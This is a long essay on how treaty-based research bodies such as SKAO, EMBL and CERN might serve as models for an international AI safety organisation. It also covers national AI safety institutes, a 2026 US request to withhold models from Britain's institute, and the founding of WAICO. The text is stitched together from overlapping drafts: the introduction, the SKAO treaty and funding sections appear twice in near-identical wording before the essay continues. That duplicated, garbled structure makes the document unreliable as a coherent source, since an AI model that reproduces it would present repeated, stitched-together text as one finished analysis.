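# Intergovernmental research organisations and their host countries as models for an international AI safety body

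## What an intergovernmental research organisation is, and what its host country agrees to

An intergovernmental research organisation is a scientific body that several states create by treaty, govern through a council on which each of them sits, and fund with public money. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best known. Others run telescopes, build a fusion reactor or study molecular biology. Each organisation normally signs a second treaty, called a host-country agreement, with the state where it is based. In this agreement the state grants the organisation premises, tax relief, entry for its staff and protection from the host's courts and police.

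People who want an international body for AI safety research (technical work on measuring and reducing the dangers of advanced AI systems, including model testing) often point to these organisations as templates. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, lists CERN and the fusion project ITER among the usual models for joint research. It also concludes that most proposals are vague about the attributes such a body would need. These attributes matter because part of the appeal of a shared laboratory is the hope that it will keep working when two of its members are in dispute. Whether it does depends at least partly on the terms the governments signed.

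### The founding treaty

The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is a good example of an intergovernmental research organisation because its treaty is recent and fairly short. It is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa and has its headquarters at Jodrell Bank in England. In a memorandum on the treaty, the UK Government (2019) defined an international organisation as an entity that two or more states establish by treaty or other agreement "to work on issues of common interest", and gave CERN as an example.

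The *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (UK Government, 2023) names ten states that could sign it from March 2019. It could take effect only after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and any two of the others had ratified it, so each of the three states offering land could have stopped the project at the outset by refusing to ratify. The convention came into force on 15 January 2021.

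From that day SKAO had legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. SKAO owns what it buys, not Britain or China, which were both among the first seven signatories. It is also generally responsible for its own debts. *First report on the settlement of international disputes* (Reinisch, 2023) cites a 1995 resolution by the Institute of International Law, a society of legal scholars, which found no general rule that makes a state liable for an organisation's obligations merely because it is a member. A treaty can make members liable, and SKAO's does so for debts left over if the organisation dissolves.

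Each member has one vote in the council, and ordinary decisions need two thirds. Admitting a new member, approving a host-country agreement or deciding who pays what needs unanimity. But absent and abstaining members do not count, so a government that dislikes a decision but doesn't want to be seen blocking it can abstain. Budgets need two thirds of the members present and voting, and also two thirds of the votes when weighted by each member's share in the project, so either a few large payers or a larger group of small ones can stop a budget.

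The council appoints a director-general, who runs the organisation and hires most of the staff. They must work "in the sole interests of the SKAO", whatever their nationality. The treaty counts secondees as staff, though a secondee usually has an employer at home who can call them back.

CERN and many similar bodies are funded by assessed contributions, which are compulsory yearly payments set by a formula, typically based on each member's national income. SKAO's members instead negotiate a funding schedule, and a later revision can change what a member pays only if that member agrees. Each member owes a minimum in cash and can provide the rest as an in-kind contribution of equipment or staff. South Africa is handing over its 64-dish MeerKAT telescope on this basis, according to Space in Africa's *SKAO Signs Hosting Agreements With Australia And South Africa*. In return, members get telescope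 time in proportion to their share, and contracts for their industry that should roughly match what they put in. I would argue that in-kind contributions leave an organisation more exposed in a dispute than cash does, because other members can cover a missing payment, but a missing component may have only one maker.

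## What an intergovernmental research organisation is, and what its host country agrees to

An intergovernmental research organisation is a scientific body that several states create by treaty, fund together and govern through a council on which each has a seat. The best known is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Others run telescopes, build a fusion reactor or study molecular biology. Each normally signs a second treaty, called a host-country agreement, with the state where it is located. Under this agreement, the state grants the organisation premises, tax relief, entry for its staff and protection from the state's courts and police.

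People who want an international body for AI safety research (technical work to measure and reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems, including testing models) often cite intergovernmental research organisations as models. *International AI Institutions*, a review of forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, lists CERN and the fusion project ITER among the usual models for joint research, but concludes that most of the proposals are vague about the attributes such a body would need. Those attributes matter because part of a shared laboratory's appeal is the hope that it will keep working when two of its members are in dispute, and that depends at least partly on the exact terms the governments signed.

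### The founding treaty

The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is a good example of an intergovernmental research organisation because its treaty is recent and fairly short. It is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa and has its headquarters at Jodrell Bank in England. A UK Government memorandum on the treaty (2019) defines an international organisation as an entity that two or more states establish by treaty or other agreement "to work on issues of common interest", and gives CERN as an example.

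The *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory*, published by the UK Government (2023), names ten states that could sign it from March 2019. It could take effect only after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and any two of the others had ratified it. Each of those three states, which were offering land, could therefore have stopped the project at the outset. The convention came into force on 15 January 2021.

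From that day SKAO had legal personality, so it can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. The property it buys does not belong to Britain, China or the other five original signatories. SKAO is also generally responsible for its own debts. Reinisch's *First report on the settlement of international disputes* (2023) cites a 1995 resolution by the Institute of International Law, which found no general rule that makes a state liable for an organisation's obligations merely because it is a member. A treaty can make members liable, and SKAO's does so for debts that remain if the organisation dissolves.

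Each member has one vote in the council, and ordinary decisions need a two-thirds majority. Admitting a new member, approving a host-country agreement or deciding who pays what requires unanimity. Absent and abstaining members do not count, however, so a government that dislikes a decision can abstain rather than openly block it. Budgets need the support of two thirds of the members present and voting, and also two thirds of the votes when weighted by each member's share in the project. A few large contributors can therefore block a budget, as can a larger group of small ones.

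The council appoints a director-general, who runs the organisation and hires its staff. Staff must work "in the sole interests of the SKAO", whatever their nationality. The treaty counts secondees as staff, although a secondee usually has an employer at home who can call them back.

CERN and many similar bodies are funded by assessed contributions, which are compulsory yearly payments set by a formula, typically based on each member's share of national income. SKAO's members instead negotiate a funding schedule, and later revisions can't change what a member pays unless that member agrees. Each member must pay a minimum in cash and can contribute the rest in kind, as equipment or staff. South Africa is contributing its 64-dish MeerKAT telescope in kind, according to Space in Africa's *SKAO Signs Hosting Agreements With Australia And South Africa*. In return, members get telescope time in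 proportion to their share, and their industries should get contracts that broadly match what they contribute. In-kind contributions probably leave an organisation more exposed in a dispute than cash does, because other members can cover a missing payment, but a missing component may have only one maker.

Joining can be slow. India was on the original list of ten but ratified the treaty only in June 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and became a party a month later. A state outside the list needs the council's unanimous consent to join. No member can give notice of withdrawal before January 2031, ten years after the treaty took effect. From then on, a member that has met its obligations can leave after twelve months' notice, with no claim on the assets or on the money it has already paid.

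Expulsion is harder still. The council must first decide that a member has failed to fulfil its obligations under the Convention and call on it to correct the failure. If the member does not respond in time, it loses its vote, and the remaining members may then end its membership only by a unanimous vote. As written, the procedure covers only those obligations, so the council would have no ground to expel a state that invaded another member but kept paying its contributions. CERN and ITER have their own rules, and governments under pressure may interpret any of these rules broadly. The host is also protected because moving the headquarters or a telescope site to another country requires a unanimous vote and an amendment that every member, including the host, accepts.

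### The host-country agreement, clause by clause

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) has its main laboratory in Heidelberg and smaller ones elsewhere in Europe. It signed a treaty with Spain in 2017 for its Barcelona laboratory, and EMBL's *Agreement Between the Kingdom of Spain and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2020) is a fair example of what a host country agrees to.

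Spain provides the premises "free of charge" and keeps title to them. The space, 120 square metres at first and 800 at most, is in a biomedical research building that belongs to the Catalan government. The agreement says the premises "shall be inviolable" but doesn't define the word. The UK Government's *Headquarters Agreement* (2021) with SKAO gives the usual meaning, which is that an official with a legal power to enter may do so only with permission from the director-general or the head of the premises. The official may presume permission only in a fire or a similar emergency. EMBL's archives have the same protection "wherever they may be", and the definition of archives covers computer records and digital information as well as paper.

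EMBL also has "immunity from jurisdiction and execution", so Spanish courts can neither hear a case against it nor seize its property to enforce a judgment. The exceptions are ordinary ones: EMBL can waive its immunity, people can sue over accidents with its cars, a supplier can sue if its contract has no arbitration clause, and courts can enforce arbitration awards, attach an employee's wages or hear a counterclaim in a case that EMBL started. A separate paragraph protects its assets from "requisition, confiscation or sequestration" by the government as well as by creditors. The standard text for United Nations agencies, in the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series*, is broader, giving immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the agency waives it.

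EMBL pays no direct taxes, and no value added tax on purchases of €300.50 or more. Staff pay an internal tax to EMBL instead of Spanish income tax on their salaries. The usual reason for such clauses is that a host should not profit from money other members contributed for research.

The agreement protects entry more strongly for some groups than for others. Staff, their families and the delegates of member states are exempt from immigration restrictions. Spain must "facilitate the entry" of experts on mission. For everyone else the laboratory invites, it must take "all appropriate measures" to ease entry, stay and departure, which obliges it only to try. A laboratory that depends on visiting scientists is therefore less secure than the protections for its staff suggest. The only clause that mentions an international crisis gives staff the same facilities as diplomats for returning home.

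Equipment for the Barcelona laboratory gets unusually strong protection. Goods that the laboratory needs are exempt from customs duty and "from all prohibitions and restrictions on import or export". Read literally, this frees the laboratory from Spain's own trade bans. SKAO's members instead made their tax and duty exemptions subject to whatever conditions each member sets, expressly including import and export controls. The UK Government's *Host Country Agreement* (2024) with the European Forest Institute, a research organisation that was opening a British office, exempts the institute from "economic restrictions on imports and exports". It also allows the institute to encrypt its communications and to move its money in and out of Britain free of financial controls.

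Much of this is subject to an exception for national security. Nothing in the Spanish agreement affects the government's right to take "measures it considers necessary for the national security of Spain". The words "it considers" let the government decide what is necessary. A tribunal could perhaps examine whether Spain had acted in good faith, but little else. The Forest Institute's agreement sets a lower threshold, allowing measures that Britain "considers useful" for national security or for law and order. SKAO's headquarters agreement has no such exception, so hosts do not always insist on one. Where the exception exists, a host could plausibly refuse entry to citizens of a hostile state, or hold back a shipment to their project, without breaking the agreement.

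If Spain and EMBL disagree about what the text means, either can take the matter to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one, and those two choose the chair. If a side refuses to appoint, the President of the International Court of Justice does so. The award is final. EMBL has gone to arbitration with Germany. *European Molecular Biology Laboratory Arbitration* (1997) lists the questions, which concerned tax and customs exemption, the director-general's claim to a diplomat's privileges, and whether "official activities" include everything that tends to promote the laboratory's purposes or only work directly connected with them. The online edition of the case report dates the award 29 June 1990. Arbitration suits disputes like this, because the parties can keep working together during the proceedings. It suits a refused visa much less well, because the experiment may be over before the tribunal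 is formed.

Either party can ask to end the Spanish agreement. If a year of talks fails, two years' notice follows, so the laboratory has at least three years to move out. That is probably enough time for a few hundred square metres of laboratory, but probably not for a radio telescope. SKAO's agreements with Australia and South Africa run until it has dismantled the telescopes and restored the sites. Britain cannot end its own agreement with SKAO by giving notice. The agreement ends only if Britain leaves the Convention, or if SKAO dissolves or gives up its British premises.

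### Whom these clauses bind

Only Spain and EMBL signed the agreement, and they owe its obligations to each other. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. So if a third state forbids its firms to ship a detector to Barcelona, the exemption from import restrictions that Spain grants EMBL does not help.

A founding treaty also binds states other than the host. Every SKAO member must grant the immunities in a protocol to the Convention, as the UK Government (2021) explained in its memorandum on the headquarters agreement. Members can narrow this obligation. The UK Government's list of declarations includes Spain's declaration that the law of the state where SKAO's premises stand governs how their inviolability is enforced. Another member withheld several staff privileges from its own nationals, as the protocol allows.

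It is unsettled whether a state must respect the immunity of an organisation it has not joined, so a new body could not safely rely on immunity in non-member countries. The International Law Commission, the expert body that drafts legal texts for the UN General Assembly, adopted guidelines on disputes of international organisations on first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). The drafters argued over whether states "should" or "shall" respect immunity, and settled on the phrase "is to be respected". *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) explained that a later commentary would discuss the status of immunity in customary law, "if any". Under the guidelines, organisations should also try to resolve their disputes with private parties, and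 must provide suitable means for doing so.

Private companies are outside these treaties too. A manufacturer supplies equipment, data or software under an ordinary contract, which it can decline to sign or renew. A host could pass a law requiring its companies to cooperate, but neither the Spanish agreement nor SKAO's obliges it to. This is a bigger problem for a body that would study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, than for an observatory that owns its telescopes, because private companies own most frontier models.

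### Four ways to arrange the work

The cases differ in how many hosts they depend on. CERN and ITER each concentrate their work in one central laboratory, which makes for efficient engineering and leaves a great deal to the goodwill around a single site. (CERN's straddles a border, so it has two hosts.)

EMBL operates several sites under one treaty. Its founding agreement, in the United Nations (1974) treaty series, established a single "intergovernmental institution" with headquarters at Heidelberg, and EMBL has a separate site agreement with each state where it works. SKAO has the same structure. Each organisation has one council and one budget for all its sites, so a dispute with one host need not close the sites elsewhere, although SKAO's telescope in Australia could not replace the one in South Africa.

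CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, is looser. Each centre is a legal person with its own host, and the network is held together largely by common funding. The loosest arrangement is a national laboratory that admits foreigners, such as Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory near Chicago. It needs no founding treaty and is the quickest to set up, but foreign scientists need one government's permission to work there. Proposals for AI bodies do not fit neatly into any one of these types. The review of AI institutions describes a proposal by the researcher Charlotte Stix for a central headquarters with affiliated laboratories, which would do most of the research.

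An organisation can be international without having been founded by governments. National scientific academies set up the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, and partners from several countries can also found a company under the host's law. Such a body is subject to ordinary domestic law unless the host grants it special status, so the local courts, tax office and parliament have their normal powers over it. A treaty body gives up some things in exchange for its immunities. SKAO's *Our legal status* says that SKAO can be neither a registered company nor a charity in Britain. An academy may also be able to stay in an institute that its government would have left, though the government may put pressure on the academy.

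### The test for each case

A bilateral dispute here means a conflict between two states that starts outside the organisation, such as a war, sanctions, an export ban or a quarrel over access. The test is whether five things continued during the dispute.

| | What has to continue | Clauses that help | What can still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | People from both states keep their posts and can enter the host country | Exemption from immigration rules, immunity for official acts | The host's security measures, a home employer that recalls secondees |
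| Money | Both states pay, and the payments arrive | Agreed contributions, freedom to hold and move currency | A member that stops paying, a third state's financial sanctions |
| Equipment | Parts and instruments cross the borders | Exemption from import and export restrictions | Other states' export controls, a supplier's refusal |
| Information | Scientists from both states keep their access to data and results | Inviolable archives, uncensored communications | Companies that hold the data, governments that restrict their own scientists |
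| Membership | Both states stay in and can vote | Limits on withdrawal and expulsion | A state that leaves, a council that finds a way to exclude it |

A state may keep its seat and vote while its scientists can no longer get visas, so the answer can be yes for membership and no for staff. Even a yes in every row does not prove that the treaty was the reason, since the two governments may never have tried to use the laboratory against each other. The most informative cases are those in which somebody had a motive to interrupt the work and it is possible to see whether a clause, a shortage of alternatives or reluctance held them back.

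Members may have good reasons to end cooperation with a state that has attacked its neighbour. An organisation designed to prevent them from doing so would pass the continuity test but might still be a bad one. It also matters whether the host is a party to the dispute, because any member can obstruct another in the council, but only the host controls the border and the electricity supply.

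## The AI safety bodies that exist in 2026, and a dispute between allies over access to models

No treaty organisation tests frontier models. National institutes do that work, each as part of one government, and they depend on the cooperation of the companies that own the models. Several international groups compare the institutes' methods or summarise research, but they have no laboratories. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, which showed that one government can easily disrupt this arrangement, even among allies.

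### The national institutes and the groups around them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit. Its yearly budget is about £66 million, according to *ΗΠΑ*, published by the Greek news site reporter.gr. AISI's website describes it as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of the British state and has no member countries, council of governments or host-country agreement.

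AISI is best known for testing models before their developers release them, to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and with attracting technical staff to government for less than the private sector pays. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source testing software. But AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and only legislation could give it that power. A British law could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would be hard to apply to a model that an American company has not yet offered there.

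The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology formally established in February 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the two companies had promised the institute access to their models before and after release. Their memoranda are not legally binding, so the American institute's access was legally no more secure than AISI's. In practice, it had the advantage of belonging to the government under which both companies operate. The two institutes were partners at the time. Their governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, and the American institute planned to work with AISI when giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

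Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations, among them France and Japan. Governments launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as its first members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including tests of how a model behaves in different languages and how it performs as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. These tests help the institutes agree on measurement methods, but they don't give members access to a model that its developer wants to withhold.

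Two other bodies assess existing evidence. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Experts from many countries review published research for it. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments and others, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*.

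| Body | Founding treaty | Laboratories | Guaranteed access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | None; part of a British ministry | Its own staff and test systems | No; voluntary agreements |
| CAISI | None; part of the US government | Its own staff and test systems | No; the 2024 memoranda do not bind the companies |
| Network of institutes | None; its members cooperate voluntarily | Only those of its members | No |
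| International AI Safety Report | None | None; reviews research by others | No |
| UN scientific panel | None of its own; a General Assembly resolution | None; reviews research by others | No |

The panel has the broadest political backing of the five, and the two national institutes have nearly all the testing capacity. That division works as long as developers and their home governments are willing to give foreign institutes access to models.

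### The request to withhold models from Britain

Earlier in 2026, before the dispute with Britain, the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the American government to extend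 access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to the Greek site enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the official justified the request by saying that both developers are American and that Washington treats each new frontier model the same way. The official added that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with its partners.

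Politico described this as a request for American agencies to test models before allies do, though some coverage called it a ban. For an institute whose purpose is to test models before release, such a request can have the same effect as a ban. If the American review ends shortly before the launch date, AISI has no time to run its own tests or to get the developer to fix the problems they reveal.

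The British government was in an awkward position because the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for AISI. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". An unnamed British official confirmed the American request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Publicly, the government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the United States and both companies. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately respond.

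The director stated in a letter that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, while the reports of the White House's request rest on unnamed officials from both countries. It is less clear that the request caused the lack of access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led Anthropic to keep British officials away from the model. Mint writes only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". Bloomberg had reported earlier that the company gave AISI no explanation. The Financial Times, citing British officials, linked the omission to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, which would make it partly a commercial decision. The White House's request seems the likelier cause, because Anthropic limited the model to American organisations and said it was coordinating wider access with Washington, but neither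 Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this.

### The reversal, and what AISI has tested since

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The clearest confirmation came on 12 October, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

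Argon belongs to Google, and the reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. Narayan's statement is therefore good evidence that AISI had early access to some new models, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had given it Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not list all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan spoke of working with the Americans "to retain access", which suggests that access had never lapsed.

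The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Neither account mentions a legal claim or a formal dispute procedure. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

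Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, because AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its story, and the companies may have received the request some time before that.

Of the five things that have to continue during a dispute, only information failed. AISI's staff and budget were safe because both are British, and it has no foreign members who could have left. But that independence leaves it with no say over information, the one thing it needs from abroad. The American government only had to ask two companies to do something they were already legally free to do. It didn't need to win a vote, block a payment or stop anybody at a border. Whether a treaty body would have fared better depends on who would join the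 treaty and what they would promise about private companies.

AISI has had substantial access since. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December. The institute and an American security firm had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no password to start from and no planted weakness to find. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

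The network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because it had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't normally arrange, so OpenAI was probably still cooperating closely. Help Net Security does not say when AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result doesn't prove that AISI had access before release.

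The test also makes the American official's explanation easier to believe. A government that learns of a model with these abilities has an obvious reason to check its own networks before anyone else, including its allies, gets the model. If that was the motive, it will probably get stronger as models improve, and similar requests could follow even under a president who is more supportive of international cooperation.

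Even if American companies shut AISI out for good, it could still test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute limited to open models could therefore study a given level of cyber ability only some months after closed models reached it. That would allow much useful research, but it would be too late to warn a developer or a government before the first model with that ability was in use.

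Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly conclude that AISI should depend less on its privileged access. They suggest that it support Britain's private testing industry and do more research on verification, meaning technical ways to check claims about AI systems. They also argue that AISI can act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Its origin does help its reputation, but it also makes access difficult, because Britain is home to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic and has to ask for their models.

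### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), by contrast, rests on a treaty. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

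RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists the first signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Ten of the 29 are African and twelve are Asian. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

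The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* notes that no major Western democracy signed, and lists the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and Australia among the absentees. It calls WAICO a rival to the forums those countries lead. The division is not complete. Kenya, a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, also signed the WAICO agreement. Brazil is drafting an AI law on the European model, and The Rio Times interprets its WAICO membership as a hedge. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that opened the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

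China was the first state to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, in early November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Russian government followed later that month. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree instructing the foreign ministry to notify China. It is uncertain whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the two dates may have been confused.

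The planned work has little to do with testing frontier models. According to Klerk.ru, WAICO will help countries exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies, start joint scientific and educational projects, and bring AI into industry and medicine. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in November that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. President Xi Jinping has promised thousands of training places for developing countries. The joint scientific projects could include safety research, since safety is among the stated aims, but neither government has announced a laboratory or an arrangement for access to companies' models. For now WAICO looks more like a development agency with a diplomatic forum than a research organisation like CERN.

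It is hard to judge how well the organisation would protect its members from disputes, because the Chinese and Russian announcements concentrate on its aims and membership. They leave out the rules that matter most here: who sits on its governing body, how members vote, what they pay, and which immunities China grants as host. Whatever the rules are, China's position is unusually strong. It proposed the organisation, provides the headquarters, ratified first, and is the depositary, which means it receives the other states' ratifications. A member in dispute with China would be in dispute with the host and probably the largest backer. By contrast, the Square Kilometre Array Observatory's headquarters and telescopes are spread across three countries.

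The members include Russia and Georgia, which fought a war in 2008 and have had no diplomatic relations since. Both have signed, which shows that a treaty body can attract states on bad terms with each other, at least while it requires little of them. It is not yet clear whether they would share staff, equipment or sensitive results.

The United States and China deal with each other on AI mainly through direct talks. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Unlike the network of institutes and WAICO, the talks include both of the states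 whose companies build most frontier models. But they have no shared staff or laboratory, and either government can end them at any time.

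## CERN: one laboratory, a treaty, and the end of cooperation with Russia

Unlike the talks between Washington and Beijing, CERN has had a shared staff and laboratory since the 1950s. The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to several different proposals for a multinational AI laboratory. Soviet and later Russian physicists worked with CERN for most of its history, including much of the Cold War, until that cooperation ended on 30 November 2024. How it ended is probably a better guide to what CERN's treaty protects than the decades when nobody tested the treaty.

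### How the laboratory works

Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints the documents that led to the laboratory. The first is a 1949 message from the physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne, followed by a 1950 resolution of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. European governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and twelve states founded CERN with a Convention in 1953, which took effect on 29 September 1954.

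CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organisation to fundamental research. Article II also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. These rules support each other, because members have less reason to fight over results that everyone can read. An institute that tests frontier AI models could not simply copy the duty to publish, since some of its findings would help attackers.

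Each member state sends up to two delegates to the Council and has one vote. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and budgets need two thirds of them. The most important decisions, such as appointing a director-general, starting a new programme or cooperating with an outside institution, need two thirds of all member states. Abstaining on one of these therefore has the same effect as voting no, which later decided the fate of one of CERN's agreements. The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO), by contrast, does not count abstentions.

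Members pay assessed contributions in proportion to their national income, averaged over three years. In 2026, Germany pays 20.4 per cent of the total (252 million Swiss francs), Britain 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent and has the same vote as Germany. The large payers have more influence in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. To recommend CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee needed the support of more than half of the members voting, and those supporters had to provide at least 51 per cent of all contributions, according to the report's cover page. The four largest payers provide 58 per cent, so together they could have withheld the recommendation.

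CERN has 25 member states and 11 associates, which pay less, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. The associates include Ukraine, India, Pakistan, Cyprus and Türkiye, although Türkiye does not recognise the government of Cyprus. Members' contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs. In 2025 CERN received 1.44 billion in revenue, spent 1.40 billion and ended the year with an accumulated budget deficit of 220 million. It employed the equivalent of about 2,680 full-time staff and hosted another 1,235 graduates and fellows.

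Most of the people who do physics at CERN are employed by universities and institutes around the world. CERN (2025) counted more than 12,000 of these users at the end of 2024. CERN builds and runs the accelerators, which collide particles at high energy. The visiting institutes and their funding agencies are responsible for financing, building and operating the experiments, including the detectors that record the collisions. CERN covers only part of the experiments' cost. In 2025 it spent 125 million francs on running its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and 18 million on ATLAS, the largest general-purpose detector there.

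This division lets a country take part without joining the organisation. The United States is not a member, yet its institutes had about 2,100 users at CERN at the end of 2024, more than the institutes of any member state. But a visiting physicist's place depends on an agreement covering their home institute, and the Convention gives non-members no right to such an agreement.

CERN has two host countries, with main sites at Meyrin in Switzerland and Prévessin in France, and the LHC's 27-kilometre tunnel crosses the border. The CERN Convention gives little of the protection that a host-country agreement normally provides. Article IX leaves immunities to separate agreements between CERN and each member, and requires the agreements with the host states to regulate their "special relations" with CERN as well. Members must make it easier for people and scientific information to move between them,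 but they keep their own immigration laws and may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Having two hosts is not obviously safer than having one, because CERN needs the goodwill of both countries to run a machine that lies under both.

### What CERN has achieved

Experiments at the LHC discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 (Superinteressante, *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo*, 2026). Theorists had predicted this particle in the 1960s as part of an explanation of why other particles have mass. The LHC's four main experiments submitted about 250 papers in 2025, and ATLAS found evidence that the Higgs boson very rarely decays into two muons, heavier relatives of the electron.

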